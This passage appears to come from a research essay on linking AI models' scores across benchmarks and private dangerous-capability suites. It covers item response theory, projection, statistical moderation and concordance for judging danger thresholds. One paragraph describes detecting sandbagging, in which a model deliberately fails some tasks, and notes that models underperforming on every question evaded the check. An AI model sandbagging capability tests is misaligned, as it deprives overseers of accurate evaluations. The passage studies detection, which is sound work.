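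Safety behavior fits a single scale even less well. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They calibrated each benchmark separately, then looked for common dimensions among the 134 models with complete data. One dimension explained 47 per cent of the variation between models' abilities, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. They chose three dimensions, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

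Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Ability on two benchmarks of refusing harmful requests correlated strongly and negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on a benchmark of answering harmless requests that look harmful. Making a model refuse more could therefore raise its score on the first kind of benchmark and lower its score on the second. An average of the two would mostly reflect how many benchmarks of each kind the analyst had included, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject a single safety score.

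### How many models a scale needs

Even if the tasks measure one ability, there may be too few models to estimate the scale. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulations in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They generated artificial answers from question difficulties and ability distributions based on six public benchmarks, so they knew the true values. Then they tried to recover those values with four estimation methods, including a type of neural network that *Lost in Benchmarks?* had proposed for the purpose.

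Across 18,000 combinations of conditions, the traditional methods sometimes could not handle large benchmarks. The faster methods could, but their rankings and question estimates were unreliable when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. According to *Model or Scaffold?*, Jiang and colleagues found that 30 models were too few to estimate the questions' properties well. A linking group of frontier models would have fewer than 30 members, and their abilities would probably form clusters.

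The same weakness appears in real data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and calibrated the questions separately on each. On one benchmark, the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half kept only 28 per cent of it in the second. On another benchmark, the figure was 38 per cent. Prior assumptions that discouraged extreme values raised these figures to 68 and 76 per cent. A developer that used results from a small group of models to pick its best tasks could therefore easily pick tasks that had separated those models by luck.

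Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that any analyst can run. The analyst fits the formula to the real results, treats the estimates as true, and uses them to generate artificial results for the same number of models and tasks. The analyst then fits the formula to the artificial results to see how closely it recovers the known values. If it fails on data that follow the formula perfectly, it can't be trusted on real data, which may not follow it. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because the artificial models have no special strengths or weaknesses.

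Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two links that analysts need when a benchmark changes. The first connects versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, using seven AI systems that METR had measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, the link has a slope of 1.206, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If the slope were 1, every horizon would change by the same factor between versions. With a slope of 1.206, if one system's horizon was four times another's on version 1.0, it would be about 5.3 times the other's on version 1.1. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.13 and 1.28.

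The second link connects MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the harder MMLU-Pro, through six models. Its slope depends on the units in which the analyst expresses the scores:

| Scale for the scores | Slope of the link from MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| Log-odds, as in item response theory | 0.98 |
| Probit, a similar scale based on the bell curve | 1.04 |
| Percentages | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the percentage | 1.98 |

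All four rows use the same scores, but in the first two the new benchmark appears harder by about the same amount for every model, while in the last two it appears to widen the gaps between models. Costa points out that MMLU-Pro also changed the content and the answer options, so no choice of units would make the two benchmarks parallel forms.

Both links could reliably detect only slopes that were at least about 25 per cent away from 1. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 per cent difference would take between 23 and 31 shared systems, if their scores were as noisy and as widely spread as those in the sample. Choosing systems that cover the whole range of scores would reduce the number needed, but a danger threshold concerns the top of the range, where there are the fewest systems to choose from.

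### When a fitted scale amounts to calibration

Mislevy's account of linking provides a criterion for judging these scales. If the tests measure the same thing, changing the mix of tasks or the linking group should not change comparisons between test takers, apart from random error. If some kinds of task favour some kinds of test taker, the comparisons depend on the mix, and the analyst has only carried out statistical moderation, whatever formula they used.

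The choice of linking group can change a result. Suppose that developer A's suite rewards coding and developer B's suite rewards planning, and that every task in both has a true difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. "Coder" models have an ability of 1 at coding and −1 at planning, and "planner" models have the reverse, so each model's average ability is 0. A new planner model takes only A's suite and solves 27 per cent of it. The analyst assumes that each model has a single ability and uses the linking group to estimate the difficulty of A's suite.

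| Linking group | Estimated difficulty of A's suite | Estimated ability of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Only coders | −1 | −2 |
| Equal numbers of coders and planners | 0 | −1 |
| Only planners | 1 | 0 |

The new model's answers are the same in every row. Solving 27 per cent of A's suite looks poor when the linking group consists of coders, because the suite then looks easy, but average when the group consists of planners. The estimate therefore describes the model's position relative to the group, which is what statistical moderation provides. The errors would cancel out if the new model also took B's suite, but the link is needed because nobody has run the model on both suites. If every model were as good at planning as at coding, every group would give the same estimate and the scale would be calibrated.

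By this criterion, the attempts differ a good deal:

| Scale | What happens with other tasks or models | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, within one benchmark | Question estimates carry over reasonably well to new families of models | Calibration |
| Ho and colleagues | Claude and Gemini models depart from the predictions in opposite directions on coding and vision | Statistical moderation between benchmarks of different skills |
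| *The Price of Intelligence* | The order of models survives the loss of six anchors, but the distances do not | Statistical moderation, with a stable order |
| Lin and Lin | Rankings depend on which benchmarks developers report | Statistical moderation |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Some safety benchmarks rank models in nearly opposite orders | Calibration within a benchmark, no single scale across them |

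The scales in the weaker rows are still useful. Ho and colleagues wanted to follow progress over several years, and the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is much larger than most effects of specialization. But they report that the ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of each other. With gaps that small, a developer's emphasis on coding or vision could determine which model ranks first. Comparisons near a danger threshold will often be this close.

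The high correlations that these papers report are not conclusive, because general ability alone could produce them. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across 504 models. But when Zhu analyzed five benchmarks using results for each question, the abilities estimated from a single benchmark had a median rank correlation of only 0.73 with the overall scale, and the correlation for a benchmark of chess puzzles was 0.10. A test suite for a narrow dangerous skill could correlate just as weakly with a general scale, in which case a model's place on that scale would provide almost no information about the danger.

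Checking for such differences takes many models from each developer. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, describes a test of whether questions work the same way for different developers' models. The test required at least eight models per developer, and only OpenAI (21) and Anthropic (11) had enough.

### What is missing for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic has come closest to using a fitted scale in a decision about a dangerous capability. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes results from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Anthropic distinguishes from the public one. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the card, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the public and internal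 data, so the scores are not directly comparable with the public index.

Anthropic used the scale to look for signs that AI was speeding up AI research. *Overview*, from the same set of notes, reports that ability had begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analyst placed the change. Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers and judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for earlier models. A rate of progress is a distance on the scale divided by time, and distances changed most when Zhu removed the suspect anchors. Ho and colleagues also used their own scale to look for accelerations. In simulations with no acceleration, their method reported one 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

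Outsiders could not build even this kind of scale for biological or cyber test suites, because developers mostly publish one average score per suite and run their private suites only on their own models.

Two proposals address the lack of detailed results, at least for public benchmarks. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) introduces a common format and a shared repository for evaluation results, which can record whether each model answered each question correctly. Its team showed that these records are enough to fit a simple item response model to three datasets. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing such records should be required. It uses a collection called OpenEval to show how they can help find questions that don't work as intended and check whether a benchmark measures one ability or also reflects things like formatting and leaked answers.

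Developers could safely extend part of this to dangerous capability suites by publishing the result of every attempt and the conditions of each run, with code numbers in place of the tasks. They would also have to keep the answers and the model's output private. Even task labels can be sensitive. Anthropic's test of evading DNA screening, for example, covers ten pathogens, and a list of successes by pathogen would show an attacker where a model was most useful. Code numbers would remove that information without affecting the calibration. If a suite is so small that readers could guess which task is which, developers should give the results only to an outside body.

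Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not suit every test. Experts rate some of Anthropic's exercises from 0 to 4, and turning these ratings into passes and failures would discard much of the information. Formulas for graded scores exist, but *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* notes that they require estimating more values from the same small group of models.

Results for each task would also help auditors look for sandbagging, because a model that deliberately fails some tasks may miss easy ones while solving hard ones, a pattern that is improbable under the formula. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with maximum caution on selected questions of a refusal benchmark. Their check caught at least 80 per cent of these cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of normal models. Models that changed their behavior on every question could escape this check, so detecting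 them required an earlier estimate of their ability. It is uncertain how well either method would work on a model that chose for itself when to underperform on a capability test.

Publishing the results of private suites would not make it possible to link them unless the suites shared tasks or were run on some of the same models. An outside body could run the same two or three dozen models, about as many as Costa's calculation requires, on every developer's suite. It could include older models that the companies no longer sell, and add each new frontier model when its developer submits it for testing. The results would also be enough to test whether the suites measure one ability. If they don't, the outside body could report a separate result for each skill.

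## Projection: predicting the result of a test that was not run

An outside body that ran the same models on every developer's suite could also use the results for projection, which works even when the suites measure different abilities. If a new model took only suite X, the analyst finds earlier models with the same score on X and uses the distribution of their scores on suite Y as the forecast. The forecast gives probabilities, such as a 37 per cent chance that the new model would have scored above the danger threshold on Y.

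### From one score to a range of scores

For a linking group P that took both suites, the analyst estimates

Pr(Y ≤ y | X = x, P)

This is the share of models that score y or less on Y, among those that score x on X. The average of their Y scores is the best single prediction, in the sense that no other prediction from X has a smaller expected squared error. The same estimates can also forecast the results of a whole group Q that took only X:

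Pr(Y ≤ y | Q) = Σ Pr(Y ≤ y | X = x, P) × Pr(X = x | Q)

where the sum runs over all values of x. Suppose that 10 per cent of the linking-group models with low X scores crossed the threshold on Y, and 60 per cent of those with high X scores did. If Q contains 15 models with low scores and five with high ones, the forecast is 0.10 × 15 + 0.60 × 5, or 4.5 models above the threshold.

As Holland explains, the formula is valid only if

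Pr(Y ≤ y | X = x, P) = Pr(Y ≤ y | X = x, Q)

The new group may be stronger or weaker overall than the linking group, but models with the same X score must have the same distribution of Y scores in both groups. The analyst cannot check this without the new group's Y scores, which are missing.

American students often take the PSAT, a preliminary test, about a year before the SAT. Testers periodically collect a year of results from students who took both and estimate the range of likely SAT scores for each PSAT score. Holland expects such forecasts to be useful for students similar to those in the data and less accurate for students who are very different.

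Mislevy illustrated projection with latitude and temperature. Latitude does not measure temperature, but northern cities tend to be cooler, and the correlation had a magnitude of 0.62. Knowing a city's latitude therefore narrows the range of likely temperatures by only about a fifth, because the remaining spread is √(1 − 0.62²), or 0.78, of the original. This relationship does not hold on the west coast, where the ocean also affects temperatures. An analyst who estimated it from inland cities and applied it to the coast would predict the wrong temperatures and could not detect the mistake from the latitudes.

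The range can be wide even when two tests look alike. In another of Mislevy's examples, Oregon and Arizona both scored the same student essays. Six essays with the same Oregon score had Arizona scores ranging from the lowest to the second highest. A conversion table with a single Arizona score for that Oregon score would hide this variation. Six essays are too few to describe the variation well. None got the top Arizona score, but even if a third of all such essays would get it, a sample of six would include none of them about 9 per cent of the time.

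### The chance of crossing a threshold

Standardised scores make the calculation simple. Set the linking group's average on each suite to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, and suppose that the scores follow a bell curve. If the correlation between the suites is ρ, the Y scores of models with a score of x on X have

average = ρx

standard deviation = √(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8, a model scores 1.0 on X, and the danger threshold is 1.0 on Y. The model's expected Y score is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The threshold is 0.2 above the expected score, or a third of a standard deviation, so the model has about a 37 per cent chance of crossing it. If the analyst knew nothing about the model, the chance would be 16 per cent.

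| Correlation | Expected Y score if X = 1.0 | Spread | Chance of crossing if X = 1.0 | Chance of crossing if X = 2.0 | Highest X score with at most a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 31% | 60% | −0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 37% | 84% | 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 44% | 99.8% | 0.51 |

The result for a model that scores 1.0 on X is hard to predict at all three correlations. A higher correlation improves the prediction much more for a model that scores 2.0. A regulator who wants to excuse some models from suite Y can use the last column. At a correlation of 0.8, the regulator could excuse only models that score no higher than about the linking group's average on X if the risk for each excused model is to stay within 5 per cent.

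These figures do not account for uncertainty in the correlation. With 12 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.42 to 0.94. For the model that scores 2.0 on X, the chance of crossing could therefore be from 43 per cent to more than 99 per cent. With 30 models, the confidence interval for the correlation would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.90.

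The threshold may also apply to a model's underlying ability, or true score, rather than its score on one run of Y. Holland notes that the same prediction applies, but that the usual margin of error is too large. If Y has a reliability of 0.9, random variation between runs accounts for 0.1 of the 0.36 error variance in the example. Removing it lowers the standard deviation to 0.51, and the probability that the model's true score exceeds the threshold is about 35 per cent.

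Prediction by regression is not symmetric, so an auditor can get two different answers when translating the threshold into an X score. At a correlation of 0.8, a model needs to score 1.25 on X for its expected Y score to reach 1.0, but models that score 1.0 on Y average 0.8 on X. Both figures are correct because they describe different sets of models. Models with a high X score often had some luck on X or have strengths that only X tests, so they tend to do less well on Y. Models with a high Y score likewise tend to do less well on X. An auditor who has only X scores and wants to know which models will probably cross the threshold on Y needs the 1.25 figure.

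### Predicting public benchmarks

Researchers have tried similar predictions on public benchmarks, mostly to save the cost of running them all. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Across 34 models, the correlation is 0.72 and the formula is

GPQA = 46.4 + 0.513 × SWE

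A model that solves 80 per cent of the programming tasks has a predicted GPQA score of 87.4 per cent. The 95 per cent prediction interval extends 16.2 points on either side, from about 71 to 104 per cent. A score above 100 is impossible, which suggests that a straight line with the same spread of errors at every score does not suit models that score near the top of a test.

The errors also depended on the developer, much as they depended on the region in the west coast problem. Google's models scored 5.5 points above the line on average, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points below it. If a Google model and an Anthropic model had the same programming score, the Google model could therefore be expected to score about 12 points higher on GPQA.

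Using more benchmarks improves the prediction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. When they hid half of each model's scores, their method predicted the hidden ones with a median error of 4.6 points. Removing the other benchmarks in the same category did not measurably change the error. The method uses correlations between scores and does not need benchmarks on the same subject.

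Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested 27 newer models, using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But they count each known score as a prediction with no error, which makes the last figure too low. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the errors on the 15 scores that were predicted. An auditor with one result from one developer's suite is closest to the case with the 9.2-point error.

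*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) measured how much of the variation between models such predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the earlier models' average. With five benchmarks to predict from, the figure was 0.92 for the subjects of MMLU, which more than 5,000 models had taken. It was 0.05 on a smaller version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection, with 83 models and most scores missing. For another way of choosing the five benchmarks there, the correlations in the earlier models' scores predicted a figure of 0.76, but the actual figure on models outside that group was −0.09, slightly worse than guessing the average. An auditor should therefore not judge a link by how well it fits the models used to estimate it.

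A median error of 4.6 points is compatible with an accuracy near zero, because guessing the average produces small errors when models score close together. Smola's measure depends only on how well the predictions tell the models apart, which is what a threshold requires. The two papers also used different numbers of known scores.

Prediction works better when the tests are nearly the same. In a case close to calibration, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used models' estimated abilities on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, to predict results on the 2025 edition with small errors. They warn that difficulties estimated under one set of testing conditions may not hold under another.

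Two tests can look alike and still rank models differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Two of the tasks, from different benchmarks, both ask the model to identify an attacker, but their rankings of the models agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.24. Ignoring ties, the two tasks put about 62 per cent of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.24 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37. At that correlation, a score of 1.0 on X in the threshold example would raise the chance of crossing from 16 to only 25 per cent. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 10 models, but it is a reason not to assume that two developers' hacking suites correlate at 0.8.

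An auditor could also ask a language model for the forecast, but much of the models' apparent skill seems to come from what they have read, which would not include results from private suites. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's estimates explained 50 to 89 per cent of the differences between systems on seven public benchmarks. Those benchmarks and systems all predated the end of its training data. On eight newer benchmarks, its estimates without sample questions ranked systems little better than their release dates did. Similarly, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that GPT-5.5's median error rose from 3.5 to 4.7 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks.

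### New families and stronger models

Projection is hardest for a model unlike any in the linking group. Smola tested this case by leaving out one family of related models at a time, estimating the correlations from the rest, and predicting the missing family's results from its scores on five benchmarks.

| Collection of scores | Accuracy on a random selection of unseen models | Average accuracy on an unseen family |
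|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Text-embedding models (MTEB) | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| HELM Lite, a general test suite | 0.72 | 0.38 |

The comparison is rough, because the last column gives every family equal weight. Still, accuracy fell on four of these five collections, and by almost half on HELM Lite. Accuracy also varied greatly between families. Among the text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.87. An auditor would not know in advance which kind of family a new developer's models resemble.

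Less demanding predictions work better for unseen families. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) predicts a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. For unseen families, the best method's typical error was 1.9 points, against 3.3 for a random sample of questions. *ModelLens* (2026), which recommends models for a given task, lost less than five percentage points of ranking quality on unseen families, though the loss was uneven. Neither result helps much with private suites, where the auditor has no questions from Y and needs a score, not only a ranking.

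Scores are also harder to predict when the new model is stronger than earlier ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods of predicting a benchmark score from some of its questions. All of them depended on the new model being similar to earlier ones, and when it was stronger, few beat simply averaging its scores on a sample of questions. They conclude that prediction fails for frontier models, where evaluators need it most.

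Zeng and Papailiopoulos's results suggest that accurate prediction depends more on having other models with similar scores than on having other models from the same developer. Removing all other models from the same company had no clear effect on prediction errors, but removing models with closely matching scores made predictions worse. This is a serious limitation for predicting dangerous capabilities, because the first model to acquire one has no earlier model with a matching profile.

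### How a link goes out of date

A link can lose accuracy even if the suites don't change. When Smola used 30 earlier models to predict 61 later ones on HELM Lite, the accuracy was 0.72, about the same as for a random split. Much of that accuracy came from predicting that the later models would differ from the earlier ones as a group. Measured against the later models' average, the accuracy was 0.37. On Epoch AI's data, with a cutoff in January 2025, the corresponding figures were 0.64 and −0.96. Those predictions captured the general rise in scores but were less accurate than using the later models' average as the prediction for each of them.

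Correcting a projection for past differences between developers can make it less accurate. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* includes Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after the data for the formula had been frozen. The model scored 2.9 points above the formula's prediction. Earlier Anthropic models had fallen 6.9 points short, and an analyst who subtracted that amount would have predicted a score 9.8 points too low.

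Developers can also break a link by training towards one suite. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks like those in X, and its X score rises by 0.5 standard deviations while its ability on Y stays the same. At a correlation of 0.8, the forecast for Y would wrongly rise by 0.4 standard deviations. In dangerous capability testing, a forecast that is too low is more worrying. A developer might remove the virology topics that X covers from the training data, so that the model's X score falls from 1.0 to 0. The forecast chance of crossing the threshold on Y would then drop from 37 to 5 per cent, even if the model were still as capable as before at everything Y tests. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

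One remedy is to prepare every model equally before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a method that trains each model on the type of task in a benchmark, without a separate training set. Rankings on related mathematics benchmarks agreed more closely afterwards. Using this method for dangerous capabilities would mean training many models on dangerous tasks, which few developers are likely to let an outsider do. It would also require access to the models' parameters.

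Smola does not establish how quickly such predictions become outdated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third, so including recent models in a linking group matters more than covering a long period.

### Who could run both suites

Developers already have part of what they would need. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compares its model with Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick on public and internal tests. Anyone can download these models, so other developers could run them on their own private suites too. The tests in Meta's report include the VCT and two others on molecular biology and human pathogens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses tests with the same abbreviations, each run three times as a single exchange without tools.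 If the versions and conditions match, the two sets of results could be the start of a linking group.

As with calibration, a link based only on openly available models would have to be extrapolated to frontier models. With 12 models in the group, the standard error of a prediction exceeds the basic spread by about 8 per cent for a model one standard deviation above the average, and by 38 per cent for a model three standard deviations above it. Even these figures assume that the line stays straight where there are no data. The group therefore needs recent frontier models from each developer, in versions without safeguards, which again makes an outside body the most plausible tester.

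But once the outside body has run a frontier model on both suites, it does not need to predict that model's Y score. Projection would save work mainly on the versions released between full tests. At the current pace of releases, the outside body would probably have to renew the link every few months, and sooner after a major change in training methods.

The outside body could also use projection to decide which models to test first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos propose something similar, with an estimate of how reliable each prediction is. The 20 per cent of predictions they rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points. The outside body would still have to run Y on a random sample of the models with low forecasts to check whether the link still works. If the forecasts are sound and their errors are independent, three or more of ten results should fall outside their 95 per cent intervals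 only about 1 per cent of the time. If three or more did, it should stop using the link until it had tested more new models on both suites.

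## Statistical moderation: matching positions in a distribution

A projection gives a range of likely scores, but many test users want a single matching score. Statistical moderation provides one by applying the equating formulas to tests that measure different things. Scores on two tests count as comparable if they hold the same position in a reference group's score distributions.

The SAT's verbal and mathematics scales are an old example. The College Board set both to a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 among 10,654 students tested in 1941. A student who scored 600 on each was one standard deviation above the average of those students in both subjects. As Holland explains, such a link shows a student's relative strengths but cannot turn a mathematics score into a measure of verbal skill.

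The comparison also becomes less accurate as the group of students taking the tests changes. If later students average 430 on the verbal scale and 480 in mathematics, a student who scores 450 on both is above the current average in verbal and below it in mathematics. The College Board eventually redefined both scales using students tested in 1990.

An auditor could use the same method to describe one AI model's profile. For example, 20 models might take both a biology suite and a hacking suite, and one of them might score 0.5 standard deviations above the mean in biology and 1.5 above it in hacking. Relative to the group, that model would be stronger at hacking than at biology, but the auditor could not conclude that its hacking ability was more dangerous.

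### Moderation through a third test

Sometimes no group can take both tests. For example, a French exam is useless for students who never learned French. Analysts then need a third test that everybody took, called the anchor or moderator.

Mislevy illustrated the difficulty with baseball and hockey players. Suppose a school wants to give one prize to the best athlete on its baseball and hockey teams, and nobody plays both sports. Coaches score each player on a scale that has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 within each team. All the athletes also take a third test, which has a standard deviation of 10 within each team. On a running test, the baseball players average 60 and the hockey players 50, but on a skating test, the baseball players average 40 and the hockey players 60.

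| Third test | Baseball player with 60 in their own sport | Hockey player with 60 in their own sport |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 70 | 60 |
| Skating | 50 | 70 |

Both players are one standard deviation above their team's average, so each gets their team's average on the third test plus ten points. The baseball player wins the prize if the school chooses running, and the hockey player wins if it chooses skating.

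If developers A and B moderated their hacking suites through a programming benchmark, the company whose models program better would have its hacking scores adjusted upward relative to the other's. A network administration benchmark might instead raise the other company's scores. Since both would rather appear below a danger threshold, each would have reason to argue for a moderating test on which its own models do badly.

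*Comparability Across Assessments* (Burton and Linn, 1994) reviewed English schools' long experience with this kind of moderation. Teachers graded part of their pupils' work, and an external exam showed whether one school's grades were more generous than another's. In one version, called mapping, the teacher only ranked the pupils. The pupil ranked first received the highest exam mark that anyone in the group had earned, the second received the next highest, and so on.

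The guidance that Burton and Linn summarize says the external exam should be reliable, test roughly the same skills as the teachers do, and be fair to all pupils. The first two aims conflict because an objective test is easier to mark consistently but resembles essays and projects less. The guidance treats correlations below 0.5 or 0.6 between the exam and the teachers' marks as probably too low, while a very high correlation suggests the school may not need both assessments. It also warns that one odd result can distort the adjustment in a small group. A developer with three models would be like a very small class. Mapping would give the model that is best at hacking the highest programming score of the three, even if a different model had earned that score.

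### Two ways of using the third test

The calculation for the athletes is an example of what Holland calls scaling to the anchor. The analyst links each sport to the third test, using only that sport's players, and compares everyone on the third test's scale. This is valid if each link would be the same in any group of players.

The alternative is scaling on a hypothetical population. The analyst specifies an imaginary group and its scores on the third test, then uses the projection formula to estimate how the group would have scored on each of the other two. The analyst then matches positions as if the group had taken both tests.

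The two methods can give different answers from the same data. Suppose that the imaginary group averages 55 on the running test, with a standard deviation of 10, and that running correlates at 0.5 with performance in each sport. The group would average 50 + 0.5 × (55 − 60), or 47.5, at baseball, and 52.5 at hockey. A baseball score of 60 is 1.25 standard deviations above the group's average, so the hypothetical-population method matches it with 65 in hockey, while scaling to the anchor matches it with 70. If running had no relation to either sport, the hypothetical-population method would match a baseball score of 60 with a hockey score of 60, but scaling to the anchor would still give 70.

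Scaling on a hypothetical population therefore gives less weight to an irrelevant third test. But it assumes that a hockey player who runs as fast as a baseball player would play baseball equally well, which is implausible for someone who has never played baseball. Holland notes that the weaker the correlation with the third test, the less likely this kind of assumption is to hold.

Testers have used both methods. The College Board used a hypothetical population to put the SAT's subject tests on comparable scales, with students' verbal and mathematics scores together as the anchor. Some school districts scaled each school's own tests to a common district exam. Scaling to the anchor requires a single anchor score, while the hypothetical-population method can use several. AI evaluators could therefore use both programming and network administration scores as anchors, but they would still have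 to decide which hypothetical population of models to use.

### Concordance between similar tests

Matching positions works better when the tests have similar content and purposes and a large group has taken both. The result is a concordance, like the tables that American colleges use to compare SAT and ACT scores. The current tables use results from nearly 600,000 students in the class of 2017 (ACT, 2018). In these tables, an ACT composite score of 30 matches an SAT total of 1370.

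ACT states that the tables do not equate the scores. College Board's *SAT and ACT Comparison* tells users to read matched scores as having the same rank within a group of students who took both tests at about the same time. It also warns against converting averages, because the conversion is not linear. For example, two students with ACT scores of 9 and 36 average 22.5, which would convert to an SAT score of about 1125. Converting each score first gives 590 and 1590, which average 1090.

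The two score distributions must come from one common group. In an earlier concordance study, 103,525 students took both tests within 217 days of each other. They averaged 23.15 on the ACT and 1071 on the SAT, with standard deviations of 4.86 and 194.4. The linear recipe converts the national ACT average at about that time, 21.0, to an SAT score of 985. The national SAT average was 1013, which suggests that students who took the SAT were somewhat stronger than those who took the ACT. Matching the two national averages would therefore have given ACT students about 28 SAT points too many.

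If two AI developers each reported that their newest model was in the "top tenth of tested models", readers would be wrong to treat the claims as equivalent, because one developer might have tested only recent frontier models while the other included dozens of old ones.

### When one score can stand in for another

The analyst of that earlier study proposed a rule for deciding which pairs of tests are similar enough for a concordance. Dorans (1999), in *Correspondences Between ACT and SAT I Scores*, asked how much one score reduces the uncertainty about the other. As in projection, a score with a correlation of r reduces the typical error from the standard deviation, σ, to σ√(1 − r²). The share of uncertainty removed is therefore

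1 − √(1 − r²)

Dorans required that scores on one test reduce the uncertainty in predicting scores on the other by at least half. The proportional reduction is 1 − √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Setting it to 0.5 gives r² = 0.75, so r must be at least 0.866, or about 0.87.

| Pair of scores | Correlation | Uncertainty removed | Dorans's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
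| ACT composite and SAT total | 0.92 | 61% | Concordance |
| ACT mathematics and SAT mathematics | 0.89 | 54% | Concordance |
| ACT English and SAT total | 0.87 | 51% | Prediction only |
| ACT reading and SAT verbal | 0.83 | 44% | Prediction only |
| ACT science reasoning and SAT total | 0.82 | 43% | Prediction only |

Dorans acknowledged that any cutoff is arbitrary. The third row shows that passing it is not enough. The SAT total includes mathematics, so few people would accept it as a measure of English, however well it predicts the English score. Dorans therefore compared the tests' content as well as their correlations.

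Whether two tests pass the rule also depends on who takes them. Dorans pointed out that among students with at least 750 out of 800 on the SAT mathematics test, even two editions of that test would correlate too weakly to pass. An analyst comparing AI models could make the opposite mistake by including too wide a range of models. In an earlier example, adding older and weaker models raised the correlation between two suites from 0.6 to 0.88. The suites would then pass Dorans's rule without being any better at telling frontier models apart.

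A small group of models also could not show that a pair of suites passes. With 12 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.92 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.73 to 0.98. Raising the lower end of the interval to 0.866 would take about 55 unrelated models.

### Matched scores and individual test takers

Hanson, Harris and colleagues (2001), in *Suggestions for the Evaluation and Use of Concordance Results*, examined how well score matching works for individual students. An ACT mathematics score of 18 matched a score of 42 on the numerical part of ASSET, a college placement test. Roughly equal shares of students reached each score, but only 78 per cent of students reached both or neither.

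The mismatch was worse when Hanson and colleagues tried to measure progress. For students who had taken the ACT twice, they replaced the second reading score with the matched science score. Reading and science scores correlated at 0.75. Students whose reading score had not changed appeared to have lost or gained up to about ten points on a 36-point scale.

Claims about the "top tenth" of AI models have the same weakness. If scores on two suites follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.8, only about 56 per cent of the models in the top tenth on one suite are also in the top tenth on the other, rising to about 64 per cent at Dorans's cutoff. The share of all models that are in the top tenth on both suites or on neither is much higher, at 91 and 93 per cent respectively, because most models are below the top tenth on both. An auditor interested in dangerous models should ask for the lower figures,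 which cover only models in the top tenth on one suite.

Hanson and colleagues consider matched scores appropriate for individuals only where data show that they lead to much the same decisions as actual scores. They suggest a decision zone to reduce errors. If an ASSET writing score of 42 corresponds to ACT English scores from 16 to 18, a college can place students below 16 in the remedial course and students above 18 in the standard one. Only students scoring from 16 to 18 have to take ASSET. The outside body could similarly run the second suite on every AI model whose first score was within such a zone.

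### How a few models can move the match

The position of the zone depends on the reference group. Suppose that eight models have taken suites X and Y, and that the danger threshold is 60 on Y:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on X | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Score on Y | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 |

The mean is 50 on X and 40 on Y, and both standard deviations are 12.2. A score of 70 on X and a score of 60 on Y are each 1.63 standard deviations above their means, so the analyst would conclude that 70 on X matches the danger threshold.

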